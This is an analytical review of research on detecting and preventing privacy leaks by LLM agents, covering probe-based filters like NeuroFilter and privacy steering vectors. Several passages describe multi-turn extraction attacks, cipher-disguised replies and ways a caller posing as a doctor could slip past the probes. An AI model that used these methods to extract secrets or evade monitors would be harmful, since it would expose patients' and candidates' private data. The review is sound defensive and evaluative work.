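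The two main scenarios come from *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025), which studies how a persistent caller can persuade an AI agent to reveal a secret. In the insurance scenario, the agent works for a hospital, has access to a patient's record and answers an insurer's questions about a claim. In the scheduling scenario, the agent has a job candidate's calendar and agrees on a time with an interviewer. Each scenario comes with 200 invented profiles that list a person's attributes and the value of each one.

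A rule ψ determines what the agent may disclose:

ψ(a, ρ) = 1 if disclosing attribute *a* to someone in role ρ is appropriate, and 0 otherwise

The rule keeps two of Nissenbaum's five parameters, the information type and the recipient. The scenario fixes the sender and the data subject, and the rule leaves out the transmission principle. The insurer may learn only the patient's name, age, gender, policy details, most recent hospital visit and current conditions. The interviewer may learn which slots are free but not what fills the others. The rule can be unclear in some cases. Das and colleagues treat mental health conditions as protected in the insurance scenario, but if the patient has depression now, it is also a current condition, which the insurer may learn.

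Das and Fioretto label a prompt as a violation if it *seeks* an attribute for which ψ is 0, whether or not the agent would reveal it. The clinic's email to the patient's employer would therefore fall outside their test, because the agent volunteered the diagnosis without being asked for it. NeuroFilter detects improper requests, which makes it closer to a typical harm probe than a detector of improper disclosures would be.

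They generated ten violating prompts for each protected attribute and an equal number of harmless prompts. The insurance scenario had four protected attributes and the scheduling scenario had ten. They rewrote both kinds of prompts with AutoDAN, the automated attack that Shah and colleagues also used, so that their styles would match. Pairing every prompt with every profile gave 16,000 insurance examples and 40,000 scheduling examples. A third set combined 200 prompts with 493 vignettes from PrivacyLens, a benchmark of privacy norms.

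At each layer, Das and Fioretto trained a logistic regression probe on 70% of the examples. On the remaining insurance examples, the probes' accuracy was at or near 100% in all but the first few layers of GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B. Results on the other two sets were similar. When NeuroFilter is running, the agent refuses to answer if the probe's score, w·h, exceeds a threshold τ.

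### The harm probe's failure

For the comparison, Das and Fioretto trained a probe on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak attempts, and tested it on GPT-OSS 20B's activations for the insurance prompts. The probe's accuracy was close to chance in several layers, especially the later ones.

Low accuracy may only mean a misplaced cut-off. Das and Fioretto partly address this by comparing the scores themselves, and they found only a negligible gap between the two kinds of prompt. But whether a gap is negligible depends on how widely the scores vary within each kind. Suppose both kinds have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and their averages are *d* spreads apart. Then

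best possible accuracy = Φ(d/2)
AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 65% requires *d* to be at least 0.77, which gives an AUROC of at least 0.71. If the best layer came near 65%, it held a modest signal, although picking the best of many layers afterwards exaggerates it.

Harm probes have the same trouble with cut-offs on harmful requests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that use similarly alarming words. On OR-Bench, another set of harmful and harmless prompts, the probes had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.84 in four models. But a cut-off that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. The missed prompts alone would wrongly suggest that the probes had lost the signal.

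The probes that Wang, Wei and colleagues studied in *False Sense of Security* did even worse. The researchers trained one on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using questions that chatbots are supposed to refuse as the harmful examples and Alpaca as the safe ones. On new sources, it correctly classified 94% of the ordinary instructions in the Dolly dataset as safe, but flagged only 7.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. Its accuracy on an equal mix of the two would be about 51%. This low detection rate doesn't show that the plainly harmful HarmBench prompts belong to a separate concept from the harmful examples used in training, and the same reasoning applies to the insurance prompts.

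The change of format may also explain much of the failure, because each insurance prompt comes after safety instructions and a patient's record. A suitable control would give the same hospital agent, with the same instructions and record, an ordinary harmful request, such as one for help making a weapon.

Tsatsos ran a test in which the format changed much less, though for a different purpose. He sorted XSTest into eight groups of related prompts, trained a probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. One group was about privacy, with 50 safe questions about public figures or fictional characters and 25 unsafe ones in similar words. On every held-out group, in all four models, the probe ranked the prompts better than a classifier that saw only the text. Its average AUROC over the eight groups was between 0.88 and 0.93. So a probe trained without privacy prompts could still tell unsafe ones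 from safe ones to some extent, at least when they were short, blunt questions like the rest of XSTest.

The two results are compatible. A general harm signal may respond to requests that look wrong in isolation, like those in XSTest, but miss requests that are wrong only under a particular hospital's rules. Llama Guard 4 fits this pattern. It lists privacy violation among its hazards, yet it classified all of the improper insurance prompts as safe, even when Das and Fioretto gave it the rule about what the insurer may know. Because Llama Guard is a separate model, its failure is not direct evidence about what the hospital's agent represents, but it does show that training on general categories of harm prepares a model poorly for this task.

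### What the dedicated probes detect

The rule ψ depends on a role and an attribute, but the caller has the same role throughout each scenario, either insurer or interviewer. Within a scenario, whether a prompt is a violation therefore depends only on the requested attribute.

| Request to the hospital's agent | Who asks | Appropriate? | Part of the insurance test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's policy details | insurer | yes | yes |
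| The patient's family history | insurer | no | yes |
| The patient's family history | treating doctor | yes | no |

A detector of questions about family history would get the first two rows right and the third wrong. Das and Fioretto use almost exactly this contrast between a doctor and an insurer to explain why privacy depends on context, but their probes could reach 100% without representing the recipient. The insurance prompts hold the setting fixed and vary the information, the reverse of Wang, Xiong and Shu's matched pairs, such as the two about Alex's depression.

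One of Das and Fioretto's own experiments supports this reading. They trained a separate probe for each protected attribute, using prompts that asked for it and general prompts that did not mention it. This training did not require the probes to distinguish improper requests from proper ones. A weighted combination of the probes still separated improper insurance requests from proper ones with over 90% accuracy in most of the later layers of Qwen 2.5 32B.

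They suggest that the directions for privacy violations arise largely from combining directions for sensitive attributes. That would be convenient for developers, who could train one probe per attribute and switch on the ones a setting requires. But the developer would then be supplying the privacy norm by choosing the probes. Someone would have to switch off the family-history probe for a conversation with a doctor, because its score would be the same whoever was calling.

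Refusal is another possible explanation. In the insurance and scheduling tests, the agent's instructions list what is private and tell it to answer requests for that information with a set refusal message. A probe could pick up the model preparing that refusal, or a more general signal that the request conflicts with its instructions. Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal, which suggests that the two need separate tests. The probes still worked on PrivacyLens, where Das and Fioretto gave the models no safety instructions, and this counts against the refusal explanation. For the other two scenarios, one could replace the privacy rule with an arbitrary one, such as never revealing which floor the patient's room is on. If the probe responded to questions about the floor, it would be tracking the instructions rather than privacy.

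A more basic problem is that the training and test data may share prompts. The 16,000 insurance examples contain only 80 distinct prompts, each paired with 200 profiles. Das and Fioretto made sure that no pair of prompt and profile appeared in both sets, but this does not prevent the same prompt from appearing in both with different profiles. If they assigned pairs at random, about 140 of each prompt's pairs went into training and 60 into the test.

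A probe could then succeed by memorising prompts. Suppose that each prompt and each profile has its own vector, and that an activation is the sum of the two. The 280 vectors would normally be linearly independent in a space of 5,120 dimensions, the width of Qwen 2.5 32B, so some *w* would give every violating prompt a score of 1 and every harmless prompt and every profile a score of 0. A probe using *w* would classify every test pair perfectly, even if the prompts had been labelled at random. Real activations are not simple sums, but this simplified case shows why 4,800 test examples may provide much less evidence than their number suggests. An easy check would be to shuffle the labels among the 80 prompts and retrain the probe.

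*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers of malicious prompts more strictly, holding out whole datasets so that a classifier couldn't benefit from having seen other prompts from the same source. It also merged two of its 18 datasets before splitting the data, because they used identical system prompts.

PrivacyLens again provides the better evidence for NeuroFilter. For that benchmark, Das and Fioretto had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write separate prompts for training and testing, so memorising prompts would not help the probes. Each set had 50 violating and 50 harmless prompts, in styles ranging from commands to role-play. They also tested attacks that AutoDAN had refined using the model's internal feedback, and attacks that told the agent to disguise its reply with a simple letter cipher. The probes remained perfectly accurate in nearly every layer. The cipher would defeat a filter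 that checks the agent's replies, but not one that looks for particular words in the request, because the request was still in plain language.

### Insurance and scheduling at right angles

Das and Fioretto also argue for context-dependence on the grounds that their insurance and scheduling directions are at right angles. In Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, the cosine between the two averaged 0 across layers, about what two random directions would give.

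This is what one would expect of two attribute detectors. The insurance probe has to distinguish family history from policy details, and the scheduling probe has to distinguish a confidential meeting from a free slot. A model could have the same signal for "this person shouldn't be told this" in both cases without either probe using it, because logistic regression uses whichever differences best separate its training examples, and the attribute alone is enough to separate them.

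When a few hundred vectors occupy thousands of dimensions, many different choices of *w* separate them perfectly. Two accurate probes for the same scenario could therefore also be nearly at right angles, and only a baseline would show whether they are. For example, before drawing conclusions from how far a harmfulness direction rotated during further training, Tsatsos measured, as a baseline, the rotation of 38 directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

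Shah and colleagues found nearly parallel harm directions, while Das and Fioretto describe a separate direction for every context. The contrast sets could explain this apparent contradiction. Shah and colleagues' probes shared safe prompts, which could have made their directions more similar, but the insurance and scheduling probes did not. Applying the insurance probe directly to scheduling requests would be more informative than comparing angles, particularly if the requests in both scenarios varied the recipient and kept the attribute the same.

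### Monitoring a conversation

Callers can draw out a secret over several messages. In experiments by Das and colleagues, an attacking model planned ahead, kept up the appearance of an ordinary claim and adapted its questions to the agent's answers. It obtained the family history of 65% or 75% of 20 patients, depending on how far ahead it planned. With a 70-billion-parameter attacker, the share rose to 90%. An earlier attack that sent unconnected messages succeeded with 15% in the same number of attempts.

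Some leaks revealed private information indirectly. In one conversation, the hospital's agent mentioned that the patient was taking sertraline, an antidepressant, and the attacker correctly inferred that the patient had depression. A filter that checks each message for questions about mental health could easily miss a question about prescriptions.

Das and Fioretto therefore extended the probe to changes between turns. Let *hₜ* be the activation at turn *t*, when the model has read the conversation up to that point. They define the "activation velocity" as the change since the previous turn, train a probe on these changes to get weights *u*, and add up the scores:

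vₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁
Cₜ = u·v₁ + u·v₂ + … + u·vₜ

NeuroFilter raises an alarm when the cumulative drift, Cₜ, exceeds a threshold. This is meant to catch conversations that move steadily towards a violation even though each message may look harmless.

The sum is simpler than it looks. Each activation between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

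Cₜ = u·(hₜ − h₀)

Here *h₀* is the activation at the starting point, so the score depends only on where the conversation began and where it is now. If *u·h* goes from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3 in one conversation and from 0 to 0 to 0 to 3 in another, both have a drift of 3. Cumulative drift is in effect an ordinary probe score measured from the start of the conversation. Subtracting the starting point may still be useful, because it removes much of what is specific to a given patient or set of instructions. The current activation also reflects earlier messages, since the model processes them again at each turn, but the score does not directly measure whether the change was gradual.

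In the insurance tests, this score detected every attack within three turns, and the earliest leak came at turn four. In the scheduling tests, the score took about six turns to reach perfect accuracy, but the earliest leak came at turn 15. A monitor this quick could stop an attack before any information leaked.

The speed also makes it unclear what the probe detected. These attackers try to sound plausible and often approach the secret gradually, so some may not have asked for anything improper by turn three. The model's activations may have reflected where the questions were heading, or the probe may have responded to the attackers' writing style. To test other styles of attack, Das and Fioretto had a live attacker use Crescendo, a technique that escalates gradually over many turns, against the agents. With the threshold they had chosen by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part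 of the training data, the monitor missed up to 55% of these attacks after 20 turns in GPT-OSS 20B. With a threshold of zero, it caught all of them within ten turns in all three models.

This is evidence of transfer between attacks, but GPT-4o mini wrote both the insurance attacks and the Crescendo attacks, so the two sets may share its style. Das and Fioretto also recommend the threshold of zero after comparing both settings on the same conversations, so that threshold's perfect score needs to be confirmed on new ones.

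They ran a harder test on "mosaic" attacks, which split a forbidden request into a series of harmless-looking questions whose answers together provide what the attacker wanted. Their data, 450 attacks and 450 benign conversations, covered hate speech, explicit content, criminal advice and other subjects besides privacy. Averaged over turns, accuracy was between 87% and 89% in the three models, and it varied by at most about 2.4 points across five different splits of the data. One direction therefore detected many unrelated kinds of harm fairly well, which counts against their claim that there is no general harmfulness concept, unless the direction was picking up some difference in how the benchmark's attacks and benign conversations were written.

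### Missed attacks and false alarms

Das and Fioretto compared NeuroFilter with Llama Guard 4, a probe built on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and an LLM firewall. The firewall uses language models to check messages and data against policies derived from earlier conversations. All the results below are for the insurance scenario, with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct for single requests and the 32B version for conversations.

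| Filter | Setting | Attacks missed | Cost to legitimate users, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | single requests | 100% | no false alarms |
| SAE probe | single requests | 0% | 0.0054% false alarms |
| NeuroFilter | single requests | 0% | no false alarms |
| Llama Guard 4 | conversations | 100% | no false alarms |
| LLM firewall | conversations | 2.5% | 100% of tasks failed |
| NeuroFilter | conversations | 0% | 0.05% false alarms |

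The two small percentages, 0.05% and 0.0054%, can't be right because each is lower than the rate a single false alarm would produce. The conversation test had at most 20 harmless conversations of 20 turns each, so one flagged turn would be at least 0.25% of turns, and one flagged conversation at least 5% of conversations. The 0.05 is probably a proportion, equal to one conversation in 20. The SAE probe's 0.0054 is probably a proportion too, because one false alarm among roughly 2,400 harmless test prompts would be 0.04%.

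A 5% false alarm rate would produce about 50 false alarms for each real attack if one caller in a thousand were an attacker. With GPT-OSS 20B, the monitor flagged 25% of harmless conversations at the second turn. Harmless callers in Das and colleagues' tests usually finished within two to five turns, so an alarm at the second turn would interrupt many of them. Both the false alarm rate and the perfect detection rate are imprecise estimates because there were so few conversations.

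The firewall's 100% came from its data filter, not from mistaking every honest caller for an attacker. The filter removed all the key details from the patient's record, including those the insurer was entitled to, so the hospital's agent could not complete any claims. A less strict configuration might do better.

NeuroFilter also had an advantage over Llama Guard because it was trained on labelled examples of the rule it had to enforce. None of the three alternatives is a simple classifier trained on the words of the same prompts, which might do very well for four protected attributes. Tsatsos argues that every probe should be compared with a text-only classifier on at least one dataset the probe was not trained on. His harm probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on XSTest, but by only 0.03 in one model on OR-Bench.

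The SAE result also suggests that the insurance task is easy. Das and Fioretto trained the autoencoder on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and weighted its features by how much more active they were on violating prompts than on harmless ones. An autoencoder trained on such stories is unlikely to have a feature for medical confidentiality, yet accuracy reached 99.58% at the best layer. Researchers disagree about whether SAE probes can match ordinary ones in general, and this test can't resolve the disagreement because both kinds are nearly perfect on it.

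### Speed, cost and updates to the model

NeuroFilter's great advantage is that it needs very little extra computation. The agent has to compute its activations anyway, and the filter adds one dot product, or 10,240 arithmetic operations for a vector of 5,120 numbers. Llama Guard took between 0.38 and 0.52 seconds per message, and the firewall took between 2 and 5 seconds. Das and Fioretto list about 0.1 microseconds for their probe in the 7B model and 3.22 nanoseconds in the 32B model. The 32B time is about 30 times shorter even though the calculation is longer, so the two figures are probably not the same kind of measurement, but either delay would be imperceptible.

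The reduction in training compute is less certain. Das and Fioretto write that preparing the firewall takes 4.08 million times as much compute as training NeuroFilter, but their table gives that factor for the SAE probe and 270,000 for the firewall. The table's operation counts, 1.13 quadrillion for the firewall and 4.47 billion for NeuroFilter, give a ratio of about 253,000.

Even this ratio compares different things, because the firewall's figure includes running language models to write its policies, while NeuroFilter's covers only fitting a classifier to stored activations. At about two operations per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters needs roughly 64 billion operations to read a single token, which is 14 times the compute listed for training the probe. Producing the activations must therefore have taken far more compute than the fitting. NeuroFilter would probably still use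 less compute overall, but by much less than a factor of 250,000.

Developers also have to maintain a probe as the model changes. Storing the weights of Qwen 2.5 32B at lower precision made little difference to NeuroFilter's accuracy. But when Das and Fioretto trained probes on the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B and applied them to the instruction-tuned version, accuracy fell in most layers, although several later layers kept high accuracy. They attribute the loss to a change in the privacy direction and recommend retraining the probes after every round of fine-tuning.

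A shifted cut-off may be part of the problem. Tsatsos moved harm probes from four base models to their instruction-tuned successors and to reasoning models trained on another model's output. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest, which measures how well the probes rank harmful prompts above benign ones, changed by no more than 0.03. The cut-offs were less stable. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmful-sounding but benign prompts in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models. If privacy probes behave the same way, a developer could repair some of the damage by resetting the cut-off on a small set of labelled requests. But Das and Fioretto also found that the gap between the scores of violating and harmless prompts became smaller and more erratic after fine-tuning, which a new cut-off would not fix.

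Changing the privacy rule would require more than a new threshold. As Das and Fioretto acknowledge, NeuroFilter enforces only the norms in its training data, and a hospital would need different probes for its conversations with insurers and with doctors. Something outside the probes would have to identify the caller and select the right probe. A caller who passed as a doctor could then ask about family history without being flagged.

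## Privacy vectors from a legal taxonomy, with damage to reputation

Das and Fioretto trained a separate probe for each setting, and each probe enforced one list of what one kind of caller may learn. In *Steering Representations, Safeguarding Privacy*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) instead built one vector for each of twelve language models, using texts about every kind of privacy problem in a well-known legal taxonomy, from surveillance to blackmail. When steered with these vectors, most of the models got better at telling violations from harmless texts, and many gave safer replies. But some of the gains look like changes in how readily a model answers "violation", and the experiment doesn't separate a privacy signal from a general signal of wrongdoing.

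### Sixteen kinds of privacy problem

The legal taxonomy comes from Daniel Solove's *A taxonomy of privacy* (2006), which sorts privacy problems into sixteen kinds in four groups. Solove complained that courts treat privacy as one vague thing and so confuse different problems or miss them altogether.

| Group | Kinds |
|---|---|
| Information collection | surveillance; interrogation (pressing someone for personal information) |
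| Information processing | aggregation (combining scattered facts about a person); identification (linking data to a person); insecurity (protecting data carelessly); secondary use (using data for a new purpose); exclusion (keeping people uninformed about their own records) |
| Information dissemination | breach of confidentiality; disclosure; exposure; increased accessibility; blackmail; appropriation (using someone's identity for one's own ends); distortion |
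| Invasion | intrusion (disturbing someone's solitude); decisional interference (meddling in someone's private decisions) |

Five of the kinds, all in the dissemination group, concern reputation or confidence. Enterprivacy Consulting Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, a one-page chart of Solove's scheme, gives each a definition and an example. Disclosure means revealing *true* information that affects a person's security or how others judge their character. Distortion means spreading false or misleading information, as when a creditor reports a paid bill as unpaid. Exposure means revealing nudity, grief or bodily functions, as when a shop makes a customer undress and so reveals a colostomy bag. Blackmail means threatening to disclose personal information. Breach of confidentiality means breaking a promise to keep information secret.

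The clinic's email to the patient's employer is both a disclosure and a breach of confidentiality. Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, a summary of Solove's article, describes the harm of disclosure as damage to reputation and the harm of a breach as betrayal of trust. The clinic has therefore betrayed the patient's trust even if the employer thinks no less of the patient.

Solove (2026), in *Against Privacy Essentialism*, still maintains that the sixteen kinds have no common element, only overlapping similarities like those among members of a family. He thinks any element broad enough to cover them all would cover nearly everything. If he is right, this is a problem for finding a single privacy direction, because averaging over all sixteen kinds keeps what they have in common, which may be something as broad as "someone is being wronged".

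The taxonomy also provides no rule for deciding whether a particular case is a violation, so a researcher who wants to label texts "violation" or "no violation" has to get one from somewhere else. Solove counts surveillance as a privacy problem because it discourages lawful activities and gives power to the watchers, but he accepts that its benefits sometimes outweigh these harms. The legal scholars María Angel and Ryan Calo object that his approach provides no useful way to decide what counts as a privacy problem at all. Solove replies that strict boundaries do more damage, because courts then ignore harms that fall outside them.

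### 4,789 texts and their labels

For each of the taxonomy's sixteen categories, Zhang and colleagues chose three to six starting cases from a privacy and security forum and had GPT-4o write 50 similar texts. They repeated this ten times, discarding texts whose wording overlapped too much with earlier ones. Ten full rounds would have produced about 8,000 texts, and 4,789 remained. GPT-4o then labelled 3,771 of them as violating privacy and 1,018 as not.

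To check the labels, Zhang and colleagues first compared GPT-4o's with those of Claude 3.5, and report 90% accuracy. That is less impressive than it sounds, because calling every text a violation would already match 79% of the labels. They also had four people label 100 texts and calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

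The kappa between people's labels and GPT-4o's was 0.82 on 100 texts. If the people used the two labels about as often as GPT-4o did, chance agreement would be 0.79² + 0.21², or about 0.67, so they agreed with GPT-4o on roughly 94 of the texts. Zhang and colleagues then corrected the inconsistent labels by hand. The labels are therefore a fairly reliable record of what people would say about these texts. But GPT-4o also wrote the texts, and it may have written few that are hard to judge.

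### What the contrast removes

Both groups of texts are about privacy, which is the best feature of the design. Many safety vectors come from comparing harmful texts with ordinary ones on any subject, and the doctor and the recipe showed what goes wrong then: the difference includes the topic. In rough terms,

violation − unrelated text = personal topic + wrongdoing + anything specific to privacy violations
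violation − harmless privacy text = wrongdoing + anything specific to privacy violations

The second contrast is stricter because a model that recognised only the subject of privacy could not separate the groups. But the groups also differ in whether someone does something wrong. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a violation with a hospital employee who leaks a patient's condition on social media, and a harmless text with parents who use a baby monitor. A reader with no concept of privacy could sort these two correctly by asking whether anyone is misbehaving.

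The topic doesn't cancel completely either. The hospital employee and the parents differ in setting, people and information, unlike the matched pairs about Alex's depression. The sixteen kinds are also probably split unevenly between the labels, because harmless surveillance is much easier to imagine than harmless blackmail. Zhang and colleagues balanced the labels but don't describe balancing the kinds within them, so their direction may partly capture the difference between kinds, such as blackmail and surveillance.

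Zhang and colleagues did not test the same direction on wrongs that have nothing to do with information, which would be an easy check. They could compare a text about a neighbour who borrows a bicycle with permission to one about a neighbour who takes it without asking. The two texts should score about the same if the direction represents privacy violations, but differently if it represents wrongdoing.

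They did train a linear probe at each layer, using four fifths of a balanced sample for training and the rest for testing. Accuracy was higher in the middle and later layers than in the early ones, on a chart whose colour scale runs from 0.6 to 0.9. This is well below the near-perfect accuracy of probes in other privacy experiments, though that may count in this probe's favour, since sixteen kinds of problem are harder to fit than four protected attributes. However, every text was derived from one of a few dozen starting cases, and a random split puts texts from the same case in both the training and test sets. Holding out whole kinds of problem for testing would have been more informative. If a probe trained on surveillance and insecurity could also detect disclosure and distortion, the kinds would share a signal, though that signal might be wrongdoing rather than privacy.

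### Steering twelve models

At each layer, the steering vector is the average activation on 500 harmless texts minus the average on 500 violating ones. Zhang and colleagues added the vector at a single layer, at every step of generation. For each model and layer, they used a grid search to try many values of the strength α and keep the best. They don't mention using separate data for this search, so the gains may be somewhat inflated.

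They used three tests of privacy. In Solove-Judge, the model decides whether texts left over from the dataset describe a violation. In SALAD-Privacy, it answers privacy-related questions from a safety benchmark, and another model judges whether the replies are safe. The third test uses the ratings from −100 to 100 in ConfAIde's Tiers 2.a and 2.b. The table shows results for six of the twelve models, before and after steering. The last column gives perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well.

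| Model | Solove-Judge accuracy | Safe replies | ConfAIde 2.a average | ToxiGen accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51% → 55% | 64% → 78% | 68 → 12 | 43% → 40% | 3.4 → 4.1 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 50% → 69% | 83% → 75% | −86 → −8 | 41% → 55% | 2.9 → 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% → 51% | 72% → 72% | −5 → −5 | 43% → 43% | 3.1 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 76% → 78% | 33% → 58% | −79 → −67 | 46% → 47% | 3.1 → 3.2 |
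| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 60% → 68% | 44% → 63% | 7 → 1 | 49% → 56% | 4.1 → 6.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68% → 76% | 85% → 77% | 17 → 8 | 57% → 55% | 3.7 → 5.1 |

Solove-Judge accuracy rose in eleven of the twelve models, sometimes by less than a point. The share of safe replies rose in eight, fell in three and stayed the same in one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the strongest case, with its share of safe replies rising from a third to well over half. Its perplexity and its score on the MMLU knowledge test hardly changed, so the vector did more than garble the text. Without a test of whether the same vector also made the model safer about weapons, the improvement could reflect safety in general rather than privacy in particular.

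Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-13B-chat became better at identifying violations but gave fewer safe replies. A developer who tested only how well they identified violations would not have noticed the drop in safe replies.

Zhang and colleagues treat perplexity below 8 as acceptable because GPT-2, a 2019 model, scored 8.6. This limit is generous, since steering more than doubled Mistral-7B's perplexity, from 3.2 to 6.6, and the result was still within the limit. Its share of safe replies rose from 63% to 82%, but a model that writes worse text may also be less able to give harmful help, which could explain some of the rise.

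The ConfAIde averages are hard to interpret, partly because Zhang and colleagues use two conflicting standards. They count a lower average as better, but they also compare the models with people, who averaged −62 on Tier 2.a and −40 on Tier 2.b. A model that objected to every use of information would average −100, the best possible score by the first standard but far from people's averages. On Tier 2.a, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse by the first standard and better by the second, while Llama-2-13B-chat went from −86 to −8 and got worse by both. An average can also match people's even when every individual rating is wrong, so the correlations that Mireshghallah and colleagues used are a better measure.

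### Better judgement or a different cut-off

The vector points from violating texts to harmless ones, so adding it should make every text look more harmless to the model. It is unclear why that would help the model detect violations.

A simple calculation suggests an answer. Suppose that a model's verdict depended on a linear score, w·h + b, with positive scores meaning "violation". After steering, the score is

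w·(h + αv) + b = w·h + (b + αw·v)

The term αw·v is the same for every text, so steering moves only the cut-off and doesn't change the ranking of the texts or the AUROC. Real models pass the steered activations through further nonlinear layers, so steering could in principle do more. But if a model's cut-off was badly placed, moving it would be enough to raise accuracy.

Several of these models had a very badly placed cut-off between harmless texts and violations. Zhang and colleagues set aside 500 harmless texts for the vector, which left 518 for Solove-Judge. Without steering, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have an accuracy of 0.5088 and an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.3432. A model that called every text harmless would get exactly these scores on a test of 518 harmless texts and 500 violations, if F1 is averaged over the two labels in proportion to their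 size. By the same arithmetic, Llama-2-13B-chat called all but five of the 1,018 texts violations.

With steering, Llama-2-13B-chat answered "violation" for about 600 texts at most, and 69% of its answers were right. It could evidently tell many of the texts apart, which had been hidden when it answered "violation" for everything. The improvement is useful for classification, but it isn't evidence that the vector made the model more aware of privacy. In Llama-2-7B the vector had the reverse effect, raising the number of "violation" answers from zero to about 80. So the vector doesn't simply make texts look harmless. It may just stop a model from giving the same answer every time.

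Fine-tuning improved Llama-2-7B's accuracy far more than adding a vector did. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on 1,000 of their texts with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Llama-2-7B then classified the Solove texts with 85% accuracy, compared with 55% for the original model with its own vector added. When they instead added a vector taken from the fine-tuned model, the original reached only 57%. Either most of what the model learned doesn't lie along that one direction, or the original model's later layers can't use it.

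### Related models and models that see

A vector from one model can also affect a closely related model. Zhang and colleagues moved vectors between the base versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 and their chat versions. Solove-Judge accuracy rose in all eight models. Llama-2-7B-chat, which had gained nothing from its own vector, rose from 63% to 66% with the base model's vector. The effect on replies was less consistent, and three of the eight models gave less safe replies. The share of safe replies from Llama-2-13B-chat fell from 83% to 59%.

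The article's text and tables give different results for using Qwen-2.5-7B's vector in the chat version. According to the text, this vector brought the chat version to an accuracy of 0.8330, better than the chat version's own vector did. In the tables, accuracy is 0.7102 with the borrowed vector and 0.7142 with the chat version's own, which would make borrowing slightly worse.

Zhang and colleagues then added vectors from language models to three vision-language models, which take images as well as text and contain a language model. On a multiple-choice test with 42 cases, the number of safe choices rose from 12 to 22 in a LLaVA model built on Vicuna and from 31 to 37 in Qwen2-VL, and stayed at 40 in a LLaVA model built on Mistral. The share of safe written replies to privacy questions also rose in all three, but the highest was 34%. Accuracy on two general tests of image understanding fell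 by at most one or two points.

The models' shared origins are enough to explain these results, which Zhang and colleagues relate to the hypothesis that different networks converge on a shared representation of reality. A chat model starts as a copy of its base model, and a vision-language model contains a language model, so a direction in one will usually mean something similar in the other. Tsatsos's harm probes also transferred in this way with little loss. Transfer shows that the direction is stable under further training, but not whether it represents privacy, wrongdoing or something else.

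### Toxicity scores under privacy steering

ToxiGen is the only test in the study that bears on toxicity. It contains nothing about privacy, and Zhang and colleagues included it as a check on general ability. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write its 274,186 toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups. About 98% of them contain no profanity or slurs, because the aim was to catch hateful statements that filters miss.

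*Eureka* (2024) explains that researchers can ask a model to classify the dataset's statements, or give it the statements and see what it writes next. Zhang and colleagues used a standard evaluation harness whose *ToxiGen* task is to classify statements as hateful or not hateful. A higher score therefore means that the model recognises hate more accurately, not that it writes less of it.

Adding the privacy vector affected hate recognition differently in the three models. In Llama-2-13B-chat, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.55, which could mean that privacy and toxicity share a representation, since the vector was made only from privacy texts. In Llama-3-8B, the score barely changed, from 0.430 to 0.428, which suggests that the two are separate. In Llama-2-7B, it fell from 0.43 to 0.40.

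None of these readings is well supported. Llama-3-8B is no evidence of separation, because the vector barely changed its scores on either privacy or toxicity. Better evidence would be a model whose privacy scores improved a lot while its ToxiGen score stayed the same. Mistral-7B comes closest, with 19 points more safe replies and an unchanged ToxiGen score of 0.4266. But Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B all began within half a point of 0.43. Because these scores are so similar, and below chance for a two-way question, the models are probably giving nearly every statement the same answer. ToxiGen can't detect a change in how such a model represents toxicity unless the change is big enough to alter that answer.

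The rise in Llama-2-13B-chat has a similar explanation. If about 43% of the statements have one label, always giving the other would score 57%, slightly more than the steered model got. The model could therefore have gained 14 points by switching answers, without recognising hate any better. People judged only about 30% of the statements in Hartvigsen and colleagues' sample harmful, so the 43% label is probably "hateful". In that case, steering made the model less likely to answer either "hateful" or "violation". This would fit a general signal of wrongdoing that affects both answers, but it would fit a general tendency to answer yes equally well. Steering also damaged the model's replies, its ConfAIde ratings and its perplexity, so its effects were not specific to these judgements.

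ToxiGen scores rose in five of the six chat models but in none of the six base models. Perhaps training models to be harmless makes them quick to call statements hateful, and the privacy vector offsets this, but the study has no control to test this explanation. A random vector of the same length would show how much any disturbance changes the scores. A vector built from hateful and benign statements, tested on Solove-Judge, would show whether the effect also occurs in the other direction, from toxicity to privacy.

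### Damage to reputation

The law treats true and false statements that damage a reputation differently. Defamation, which covers libel and slander, requires a falsehood, and Solove's taxonomy places it under distortion. The American privacy tort lets people sue over private facts that are true. *The Limits of Tort Privacy* (Richards, 2011) explains that the tort's designers aimed it at the media's disclosure of true, embarrassing facts.

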